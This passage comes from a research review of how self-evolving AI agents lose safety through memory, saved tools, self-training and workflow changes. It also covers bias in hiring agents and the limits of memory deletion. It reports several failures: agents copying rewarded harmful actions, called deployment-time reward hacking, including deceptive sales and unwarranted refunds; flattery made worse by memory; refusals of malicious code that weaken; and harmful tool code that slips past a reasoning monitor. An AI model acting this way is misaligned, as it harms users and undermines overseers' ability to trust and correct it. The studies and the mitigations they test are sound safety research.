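where $\tau_i$ is the record of what the agent did, $r_i$ is the feedback and $f$ is the update rule. After a booking, the flight agent might write a note about the traveller, save a script for comparing fares, add a second price check to its routine or train on the bookings that went well. Developers design $f$ to improve performance on later tasks. If the feedback doesn't measure safety, an update can make the agent better at booking flights and more willing to do harm.

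### Harmless work and weaker refusals

Shao and colleagues tested memory with SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past work. The agent, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, practised on 50 software problems for three rounds, and its success rate rose from 46% to 60%. The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. It refused 99.4% of them without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the answers given with the strategies were neither refusals nor successes.

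The weights were the same in both tests, but the prompt with the strategies was also longer and told the model to use past successes to help complete the current task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked whether length could explain such a result. They had agents do harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, stored the experience, and then gave the agents harmful tasks. All seven models carried out more harmful tasks on all three tests. When GPT-4o updated its memory continuously, the share of harmful browser tasks it carried out rose from 37% to 51%. With equally long extra instructions in place of the memories, the share was 38%, so the content of the memories caused nearly all of the rise.

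Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most of the memories involved described how to get a task done and gave no examples of stopping. In other cases, the memories had mainly corrected the format of the agent's commands, so it could now complete a harmful task that it had previously failed. These agents had become more capable, but not necessarily more willing to do harm. Corrected formatting explained 5% of GPT-4o's switches in the browser test and 39% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's in the household test.

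### How an agent learns to give refunds

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from good ratings. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service desk, with language models playing the agent, the customers and the evaluator:

1. A customer describes a problem or asks about a company policy.
2. The agent sees how often each possible action, such as a refund or an explanation, has earned a high rating, along with examples from past conversations. It chooses an action and replies.
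3. The evaluator rates the reply, and the software saves the action and the rating in the agent's memory.

Suppose 20 customers with broken headphones receive refunds, and 18 of them give high ratings. Another 20 customers ask about the rules for exchanges and receive an explanation, and 8 of them give high ratings. The success rates are 90% for refunds and 40% for explanations, but the refunds all went to people with broken headphones. An agent that relies only on these rates will offer a refund to the next person who asks about exchanges. In one of Shao's test cases, an agent offered a refund when a customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?"

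Behaviour can worsen suddenly. In a simulation of 100 conversations, an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B answered ten test questions after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until the 60th conversation, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This one rewarded mistake seems to have been enough to cause the change, though ten questions are too few to date it precisely.

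A larger test used 40 written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent memories of three past successes and three failures. On average across seven models, agents chose in more than 60% of cases an action that had scored well before but hurt the user or the company. Without the memories, they never did. The models differed widely. In one run, the automatic judge counted 39 harmful choices out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for GPT-5. In one medical case, Gemini only reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, although its records showed low satisfaction with such advice.

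Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because it resembles reward hacking in training but leaves the weights unchanged. Their cases make the problem look more common than it probably is. They wrote the histories so that the harmful action had the best record, and the customer service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. In a sales simulation, the evaluator's instructions were to give a high score only if the agent lied about the product. The 60% therefore measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often real customers' ratings produce one.

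### A preference that passes to another agent

If several agents share a memory, one agent's habits may affect the others. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested this with an evaluator that preferred long answers. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and the software stored the one the evaluator scored highest. A second agent, whose evaluator had no preference for length, then used the stored answers as examples when answering new questions.

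Liu used the Wasserstein distance to compare this agent's scores with those it earned using an unbiased memory. This distance is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match the other. With DeepSeek-Chat, it was 13.18 when the memory kept all the information in the answers and 2.03 when a language model had summarised them. With two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distance was zero. A preference for answers that cite authorities didn't spread in any of 15 controlled runs.

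Memory can therefore pass an evaluator's preference to an agent that the evaluator never scored, but Liu showed this for only one preference and one older model. The zeros are also weaker evidence of immunity than they seem, because Claude was run only once. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports more broadly that rewarded rule-breaking spread through groups of agents by imitation, and that current RL-based safety training gave limited protection.

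### Tools, self-training and workflows

Shao and colleagues tested tools that agents make for themselves, using 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the user first asks the agent to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent can write and save a tool for this. The next archive may contain a file whose path leads outside the folder, so unpacking it carelessly could overwrite a system file. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the saved tool was unsafe, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

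An agent that wrote new code each time might make many of the same mistakes, so the 65.5% doesn't measure how much risk comes from reusing tools. Another example shows a danger specific to reuse. An agent wrote a tool to remove details such as names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Agents were even less careful with tools from the internet. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time, and GPT-4o refused 0.27%. An attacker has to plant such code but doesn't have to choose a target, because an agent that looks for new tools by itself may find it.

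Training on self-made tasks also weakened safety. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them and learns from the results through RL. The tasks contained nothing harmful, yet every model tested became less safe. Some were base models, which haven't had the usual safety training and so had less safety to lose. But safety also fell in a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions and then trained on planning tasks it had created. SEAgent, which operates a computer, raised its success rate on tasks in the code editor VS Code from 13.0% to 40.5%, but it also stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

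The workflow experiment shows how an agent can become less safe without any change to its model or memory. A program called AFlow searched for a better workflow for solving programming problems with Qwen2.5-72B, starting from a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow made three separate attempts and chose one. Accuracy on the programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, even when they were more harmful.

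A simple calculation gives almost the same drop. If the three attempts are independent and the workflow selects any answer over a refusal, it refuses only when all three attempts do, which has a probability of $0.363^3$, or 4.8%. Real attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so this can't be the full explanation, but it shows that a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals.

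### Comparing agents that did and didn't change

Average scores before and after an update don't show whether the update caused a particular failure, so Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested agents in pairs in *SEABench*. They built a simulated personal assistant with 89 linked files, including emails, calendars, and health and financial records. One agent did ordinary tasks and updated its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. They then stopped the updates and gave it new tasks, each of which it could complete safely. Its partner, which had never updated itself, received the same tasks. The models were Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

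The agents that had updated themselves completed 47.2% of the final tests, compared with 35.7% for their partners. But they also broke a safety rule in 43.9% of the tests, while their partners never did. Part of that gap exists because the researchers' software rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the updated agent would fail and its partner would pass.

The results for all versions of the tests are more informative. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners 833 (24%). Even this comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the software searched for failures by the updated agents. But it suggests the problem isn't limited to the older models in Shao's experiments. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, although it should have hidden them by default.

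### When memory makes answers less accurate

Accurate memories of a user can also cause errors. An agent that knows what a user believes may repeat a belief it should correct, a form of flattery that researchers call sycophancy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, tested six models with four memory systems, including Mem0 and OpenClaw. They report that the average rate of sycophancy failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, depending on the system. (The results for individual models average slightly higher, at about 40% to 45%.) GPT-5.1's rate rose only from 2.5% to about 8%, while that of the small model Qwen-3-8B rose from 30.5% to at least 76.5%.

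Memories also influenced unrelated tasks. If the traveller has told the flight agent that they hate waiting, the agent can use that to choose a connection, but it is no reason to skip a backup when the agent later edits a company database. In 105 tests of this kind, personal traits such as impatience affected settings for checks, logging and approval. Averaged over the six models, agents chose badly in 39% of cases without memory and in 61% to 76% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 22.9% to at least 77.1%.

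These errors occur partly because memory systems retrieve entries that are close in meaning to the request, even when they are inappropriate. Zhang and colleagues trained a small filter, MemGate, to screen out the inappropriate ones. With GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, it cut the use of memories from unrelated parts of the user's life from 27.0% to 3.5%, and recall on the LoCoMo conversations improved slightly.

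The models without memory in Zhang's experiment knew nothing about the user, so the extra flattery could have come simply from knowing the user's beliefs. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of knowing those beliefs from the effect of the memory system. They simulated chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related question. The model received either the full chat or the memories a commercial system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

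| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The main cause was what the memory systems left out. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains why they don't, a system that saves only the user's belief loses the correction. With Mem0, the rate of flattery on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. The prompt also mattered. Even the full chat produced more flattery when the prompt presented it as memories (21.4%) than when the prompt was minimal (12.6%).

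Bensal and colleagues then replaced Mem0's extracted facts with summaries of similar length that included both sides of the chat. Flattery on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full chat, and recall on LoCoMo didn't decline. They caution that the summaries would probably get worse as a user's history grew, because they have no way to reconcile old and new information. Every chat was also written to contain a mistake relevant to the later question, and such mistakes will be less common in ordinary use.

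Stored preferences can also affect creative work. An earlier version of *Recalling Too Well* reported that creative outputs matched irrelevant preferences 87% to 91% of the time with memory systems, compared with 47% to 55% with the chat history.

### How much safety the repairs restore

Shao and colleagues tried to fix their agents by adding a warning to the prompt. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experiences only as reference and to decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to avoid harmful answers at the step where an answer was chosen.

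| Problem | Before the change | After the change | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of malicious code requests, with stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful choices based on past ratings | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Refusals of malicious code requests, with the new workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory warning didn't reduce SE-Agent's success on software problems, but none of the warnings restored the original level of safety. A warning about outside tools worked better, raising Qwen3-235B's refusals of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

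Another option is to store examples of refusals along with examples of completed work. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Shao and colleagues also proposed checking a tool when the agent saves it and again before reuse, but didn't test this. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested a similar method, SafeEvolve, on procedures that OpenClaw agents had saved. It removes unsafe steps when an agent saves a procedure, favours useful and low-risk procedures when the agent looks for one, and retires those that repeatedly lead to harm. Mao and colleagues first exposed the agents to malicious tasks, so their experiment involved an attacker, but they measured harm on later, harmless tasks. SafeEvolve reduced that harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also made the agents less useful in those tasks, so they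 built a version that tests each repair on harmless work before accepting it. That version still cut harm by 16 percentage points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the original.

Das and colleagues instead had a monitor read Kimi K2.5's reasoning before its answer went out. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools, because the reasoning could look harmless when the fault was inside the tool.

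## Unequal treatment of people whom agents remember (2025–2026)

Bensal and colleagues found that memory can make an agent flatter its user. Memory can also make an agent treat people unequally, because of what it knows about its user or what the user has told it about other people. If it remembers that the traveller is a widow on a small pension, it may serve her worse than it would serve a banker. An agent that remembers a manager's complaints about older colleagues may treat an older job applicant worse because of them, and the applicant may never learn that an agent was involved.

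### When the agent knows who its user is

*The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a user's background affects answers that shouldn't depend on it, using a psychological test of how well people understand emotions. In one question, Kevin has been in the same job for a few years and unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted. The options are pride, relief, joy, hope and guilt, and the correct answer is joy regardless of who is asking.

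The researchers gave 15 models the test with no information about the user, and again with a user profile in the instructions. They wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each of 30 profiles. In one pair, the advantaged historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and collects antique maps, while the disadvantaged one teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay library fees. The researchers dropped nine of the 42 questions because reviewers found that two such users might reasonably give different answers to them.

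The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users. Qwen2.5 7B showed the reverse, and the other eight had no significant gap. DeepSeek-R1's five-point gap amounts to fewer than two of the 33 questions, averaged over the profiles. For Llama 3.2 90B, the larger problem was having a profile at all, which lowered its accuracy by about 20 points even when the user was advantaged.

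No group did worse with every model. In a second experiment with 81 combinations of age, gender, religion and race, Mistral Large V2 was about six points less accurate for Muslim users than for Christian ones. Non-binary users got better advice than men from DeepSeek-R1 but worse advice from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding only a user's income, education or disability made no significant difference in the three models tested, although a small effect could easily go undetected with ten profiles per comparison.

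Fang and colleagues also trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-1.7B, to ignore irrelevant profiles. They paired general questions with random profiles and taught the models to prefer correct answers that the profile hadn't influenced. Training on about 500 examples changed Gemma's gap from 5.5 points in favour of advantaged users to 2.3 in favour of disadvantaged ones, and cut Qwen's from 1.7 to 0.4. Both models also became more accurate on the emotion test. However, their scores for following instructions fell, from 59.5% to 55.4% for Gemma and from 60.9% to 58.8% for Qwen. This is a drawback for a personal assistant, which is supposed to act on much of what it remembers.

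A profile can also affect whether an agent finishes a task. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents harmless tasks that required tools. Some requests began with a short description of the user's job and hobbies, and some added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." GPT-5.2's average score was 62.3% with no description, 55.7% with the job and hobbies, and 51.9% with the added sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 59.5% to 50.7% and then 44.6%, while GPT-5 mini stayed near 75%. More than half of each total drop came from adding the job and hobbies. The further effect of mentioning the condition was modest and not statistically reliable for every model, so the evidence of discrimination is weaker than the total drops suggest.

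### When the agent remembers remarks about others

An agent can form stereotypes from the results of its own decisions, but it can also pick them up from its user. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated this with six models and three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta (the successor to MemGPT):

1. A simulated user asks 100 questions, one per turn, from a general test of knowledge and reasoning.
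2. In up to 30% of turns, another model adds a prejudiced remark to the question. It may blame a group for a setback, express patronising concern or present a stereotype as a statistic. The agent can still answer the question.
3. The memory system saves each exchange.
4. Every 20 turns, the agent rates people in scenarios from a set of 3,776, using its memory but adding nothing to it. It might estimate a salary, judge whether someone will repay a loan or rate how well they would represent a brand. Within a scenario, only one trait changes, such as race, age or religion.

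For each trait, the researchers measured how far apart the groups' average scores were:

$$\text{GBV} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{s}_k - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups, $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score of group $k$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average across groups. Suppose three equally qualified groups average 70, 64 and 61 out of 100. The overall average is 65, so the groups differ from it by 5, −1 and −4. The squares of these differences average 14, so the result is the square root of 14, or about 3.7. If all groups had the same average, the result would be 0. The measure doesn't show which group scores lowest, so an agent that overcompensates in favour of a disadvantaged group also gets a higher bias score.

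The bias of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed over the 100 turns, even with the most biased remarks. Ma and colleagues suggest that commercial developers train their models more strictly against bias. Other models became more biased, and how much depended heavily on the memory system. The table shows how much the spread grew over 80 turns for two models, with and without a second model checking the memories.

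| Model and memory system | No checker | Weak checker (Llama 3.2 3B) | Strong checker (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

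With LangMem, Claude Haiku 3 became slightly more biased than the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, so a closed model isn't always safer. The remarks also had little effect on the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, probably because it picks up less from its context.

The checker has no long-term memory. When a memory appears biased, the checker attaches a label naming the type of bias and the group it favours, so that the main model can treat the remark as an opinion. A strong checker cut the growth by 43% to 55%. The weak one made little difference in most cases, and apparently missed the same cues that had failed to influence it when it served as the main model. A fixed instruction to stay neutral also did little. With LangMem, it reduced the growth by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude, partly because it led the model to overcompensate.

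Prejudice about one trait also affected judgements about others. The researchers ran simulations in which all the remarks concerned a single trait, then measured bias on the other eight. About 70% of the changes were increases. Random changes would be increases about half the time, so this suggests a real effect, but the figure counts small and large increases equally. For example, remarks that poor people are unreliable often went with lower ratings for racial minorities in hiring. Remarks about age, however, often reduced the other biases. Ma and colleagues think this happened because those remarks mostly concerned speed and efficiency, which drew the model's attention away from traits such as religion.

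### How a recruiter's history affects each stage of hiring

An agent can learn a preference from a user who never says anything prejudiced. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2026), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, built a hiring agent that remembers whom a recruiter has shortlisted. They simulated 1,000 recruiters with 10,000 job postings and used short biographies as the candidates. The recruiters' past choices roughly followed the share of men and women in each profession.

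The agent first summarises the recruiter's history. GPT-4.1 classified 73% of these summaries as favouring or disfavouring a gender. The agent then rewrites the recruiter's request as a more detailed query, and 60.5% of these queries mentioned a gender preference before the agent had seen any candidates. Next, the agent expands the query into a job description and retrieves the 20 biographies whose embeddings are closest to the description's. Finally, GPT-4.1 reranks those 20 using the job description and the recruiter's history.

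Gharat and colleagues gave higher places more weight when comparing the lists, because those places get more attention from recruiters. The first of the 20 places gets about 14% of the total attention and the last about 3%. The table shows men's percentage of that attention after the search and after the new ranking.

| How the agent works | Recruiter had shortlisted men | Recruiter had shortlisted women |
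|---|---|---|
| Memory used only for ranking | 83 → 84 | 61 → 51 |
| Search returns ten men and ten women, memory used for ranking | 53 → 58 | 52 → 40 |
| Memory used throughout, query written without gender | 61 → 68 | 37 → 30 |
| Memory used throughout, gender available for the query | 61 → 69 | 26 → 21 |
| Query written without gender, gender words removed from biographies and memory | 55 → 56 | 39 → 40 |

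Comparing the two columns is misleading, because recruiters who had shortlisted men were more often hiring for professions with many men. Even a search without memory gave men 83% of the attention in one column and 61% in the other. The change within each cell is better evidence. When the search returned equal numbers of men and women, the ranking still shifted towards the gender the recruiter had previously chosen. Removing gender words nearly eliminated this shift but didn't equalise the search results, partly because the professions differed and partly because words such as "actress" and "husband" remained in the biographies.

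The new rankings were often less fair on merit too. Gharat and colleagues counted how often a candidate ranked below someone of the other gender whose biography was less relevant to the profession. The ranking stage increased this unfairness in 77% of cases when memory and gender were available throughout, compared with 57% when gender words had been removed.

Memory made the top five recommended candidates more similar to those a recruiter had already shortlisted, raising the average similarity from 0.41 to 0.52. But this measure counts any resemblance as a benefit, including resemblance in gender, so part of the improvement may be gender bias.

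*Memories That Discriminate*, a 2026 conference paper, also reports that bias enters and spreads through several steps of a hiring agent's work, even when the model is safety-trained. It proposes adding fairness instructions during the task. Since Ma's fixed instruction did so little, any benefit would probably have to come from tailoring the instructions to the task.

### When people should get different answers

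Giving everyone the same answer can also be unfair. A 45-minute connection may suit most travellers but not one who uses a wheelchair and has to wait for help leaving the plane. If the flight agent remembers this, it can choose a longer connection without making the traveller explain every time. Memory can also help recruiters, because few candidates meet every requirement. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) describes assistants that learn over many sessions which requirements a recruiter will relax. In simulated support conversations, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that using memory improved an agent's responses but also increased how much someone could infer about the user. A short instruction not to state or assume personal attributes removed nearly all of this increase with little loss of quality.

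Many fairness tests can't measure whether a model adapts well to different people. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require distinguishing between groups. One question is which headwear a shop that bans hats might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The answer is a baseball cap but not a hijab, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

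Their two measures can be applied to memory. The first is how often a model treats groups differently when it should, so an agent that always ignores memory fails it. The second is whether the model treats groups differently only when it should, so an agent that uses the traveller's religion to choose a fare fails it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) warns that forcing identical treatment can cause serious factual errors. It suggests that models sometimes fail questions that call for different treatment because they answer an easier question about fairness, not because they can't recognise the difference.

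A developer can test an agent by changing one remembered fact and keeping the request the same. The answer should change if the fact affects what would serve the person well; otherwise, a worse answer is unfair. For example, remembering that a traveler uses a wheelchair should affect which connection the agent chooses, but not the fare for the same seat or the chance that the agent finishes the booking.

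Someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, and that decision can change the result. In Fang's appendix, Ministral 8B scored about eight points higher for advantaged users on what appear to be all 42 emotion questions. It showed no significant gap on the 33 questions that remained after the reviewers' check. Without that check, the researchers might have called the model biased for answers that a reasonable person could defend.

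The test also has to include everyone the decision affects. A hiring agent that matches a recruiter's taste may look well adapted to its user, but it harms applicants if the recruiter prefers one gender. It is useful for the agent to remember that a recruiter will accept three years of experience when the advertisement asks for five, but not that the last four people shortlisted were men, unless gender is a lawful requirement of the job.

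### Seeing, correcting and deleting an inference

People can object to what an agent has stored about them only if they can find out what it is. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 users who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. About half of the memories contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, and 35% of the users had health information stored. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. A language model did most of the labelling and agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time, so the figures for psychological and health information are approximate.

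Agents sometimes use inferences drawn from what a user said, as well as the facts the user stated. For example, when someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, an agent might guess at their health or their relationship with their manager. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) generated such inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 people and asked them to rate 215. The participants judged 77% to be accurate. They found 10% both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 7% accurate but uncomfortable. One inference attributed to a participant a detail from a job advertisement they had pasted in. Another described a single request as a habit.

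These mistakes call for different controls. Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, but they preferred to limit who could use some of the accurate ones. They were far more comfortable with the AI company using an inference than with advertisers or outside apps using it. An inference can also be true in one setting and wrong in another. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one user complained of being treated as introverted everywhere despite sometimes being outgoing. Deleting that entry would lose true information, so a better correction would record when it applies.

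*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that users should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory, including its inferences, without searching through settings menus. Current products do not fully allow this. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) gave five products details about two invented people, then compared what each product displayed as its memory with what it revealed when asked about each detail. On average, the products revealed about 21 percentage points more of the 83 details when asked than they displayed. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude. Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details, although both could recall some.

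Deletion was also incomplete. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, ChatGPT still revealed the correct detail in 26.7% of answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4% and Claude in 0.6%. Gemini revealed it in none of its answers to direct questions, but in 2.9% of its answers to indirect ones. Some of the details, such as ulcerative colitis, were so specific that they were unlikely to be lucky guesses. The test used only two invented people, so the exact ranking of the products could easily change.

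Many users don't know which control to use to make an AI forget something. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), seven participants asked the AI in conversation to forget something, two deleted the conversation, and another deleted both the conversation and the memory entry to be safe. One participant later tested whether the assistant still remembered.

Even perfect controls of this kind would not help a job applicant, because the memory belongs to the recruiter's account and the applicant can't open it. The recruiter may see nothing in it to correct. The company running the agent would have to test whether swapping applicants' genders changes the agent's rankings and, before the agent ranks anyone, check what it has learned from past choices.

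## Bias from reward training and from trial and error (2025–2026)

A hiring agent can become biased by learning from the results of its own choices, even if nobody expresses a prejudice to it. Each time it fills a job, it can pick the kind of applicant who did well before (exploitation) or try someone else and learn something new (exploration). People often explore too little. According to *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, a single rewarding early encounter can stop them from trying alternatives that are just as good or better.

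Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether language models make the same mistake. Each model played a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city:

1. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor. One person applies from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.
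2. The model knows nothing about the applicants except their groups, and picks one.
3. The model learns whether the person did well, and earns a point if so.

Every applicant had a 90% chance of doing well in every job, but the model didn't know this.

### How one failure can close a job to a group

Suppose a simple agent tries one doctor from each group, then always hires from the group with the best success rate. The Aima doctor fails and the other three succeed. The Aima now have a success rate of 0%, and no other group can fall that low after a success, so the agent never hires another Aima doctor and never gets the evidence that would correct its mistake.

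The chance that at least one of the four first doctors fails is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. The game has four types of job, so the chance that the agent excludes at least one group from at least one type of job is about 81%. Even without an early failure, an agent that stays with the first group to succeed will hire all its later doctors from that group. Its hires still succeed 90% of the time, so the problem doesn't show in its score.

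The models in the experiment learned only from the record of earlier rounds in the context window. Their weights didn't change, and each new game began without the bias. If a harness saved the results in persistent memory, the bias could carry over to later sessions.

### Models separated the groups more than people did

Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four types by how much warmth and competence people associate with them. They then measured how far each group was confined to particular types:

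$$S = 2 - \text{mean}_g\left(-\sum_{j} p_{gj} \log_2 p_{gj}\right)$$

Here $p_{gj}$ is the share of group $g$'s hires that went to job type $j$. The score is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, and 2 if each group's hires all went to one type. If every group had ten hires, with seven in one type, two in another and one in a third, the score would be 0.84. The people who played the game also scored 0.84.

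| Who chose | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each choice | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

With ten hires per group, a score of 1.83 would mean that only one or two of the 40 hires fell outside their group's main type of job. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. Claude Sonnet 4's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models do better on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, so a good result on single questions doesn't rule out this kind of bias. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still showed this bias when they made their choices through ReAct-style tool calls, scoring 1.11 and 1.42.

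The same group often got different jobs in different games, so the invented names don't explain the result. When the researchers used real labels (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and jobs that stereotypes link to each group, GPT-4o still scored 1.52, but its assignments were much more alike from game to game. This suggests that it mostly followed existing stereotypes, which may therefore matter more in real hiring than new biases do.

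In another version, each group had a 90% chance of success in one type of job and 75% to 85% in the others. Discovering these differences might have made it defensible to separate the groups, but afterwards the two models tested named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Differences this small are hard for anyone to detect from so few hires, which is also a reason not to act on them.

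### Paying for variety

Several obvious remedies had little effect. Having the models reason before each choice lowered the scores slightly, and increasing the randomness of their output made no significant difference for three of the four models tested. Asking the models to be fair helped only some of them.

Relevant information about individuals helped more than irrelevant information. In a version where the models placed refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the average score by 0.70, compared with 0.42 for hair color and tattoo shape.

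The most effective remedy was a bonus for variety. A hire earned an extra

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

points, where $n$ is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. After four Tufa doctors, a fifth would earn a bonus of 0.2, while the first Aima doctor would earn 1. That difference outweighs almost any gap in success rates that the model might think it has seen. With the bonus, almost all the models separated the groups less than random choice would, although Gemini remained biased.

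The bonus directly rewards an even spread, so this result doesn't show that the models became more cautious about limited evidence. The bonus can also reduce the number of successful hires, as it did when Wu and colleagues made each group truly best at one type of job. A developer would need to know whether such differences exist before using the bonus.

Real employers can also take a long time to find out whether a hire was a good one, according to an MIT Technology Review article reposted by Fast Feed, so it is an open question how quickly a real hiring agent would form such biases. Slow feedback gives the agent fewer chances to overreact, but also less evidence to correct a bad first impression.

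### When one reward has to serve everyone

Training can also put a bias into a model's weights. It can favour the majority when developers pool many people's preferences into a single reward model.

Suppose that 100 people compare two answers to a request for a connecting flight. One answer offers a 45-minute connection and the other a two-hour one. Of the 80 people who walk easily, 72 prefer the short connection. Of the 20 who need help leaving the plane, 18 prefer the long one. In total, 74 people prefer the short connection. A standard reward model learns rewards $r$ that match this share:

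$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{short}} - r_{\text{long}})}} = 0.74$$

The short connection therefore gets a reward 1.05 higher, regardless of who asks. Reinforcement learning can then make the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, despite the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. If that penalty has weight $\beta$ and the original model gave both answers equally often, the optimal model offers the short connection with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.05/\beta})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this probability is more than 99.99%, so nearly every traveller who needs help would get the answer that 90% of them rejected. Mentioning the need for help in the request could avoid this, but only if the training data include enough such requests for the reward model to learn the difference.

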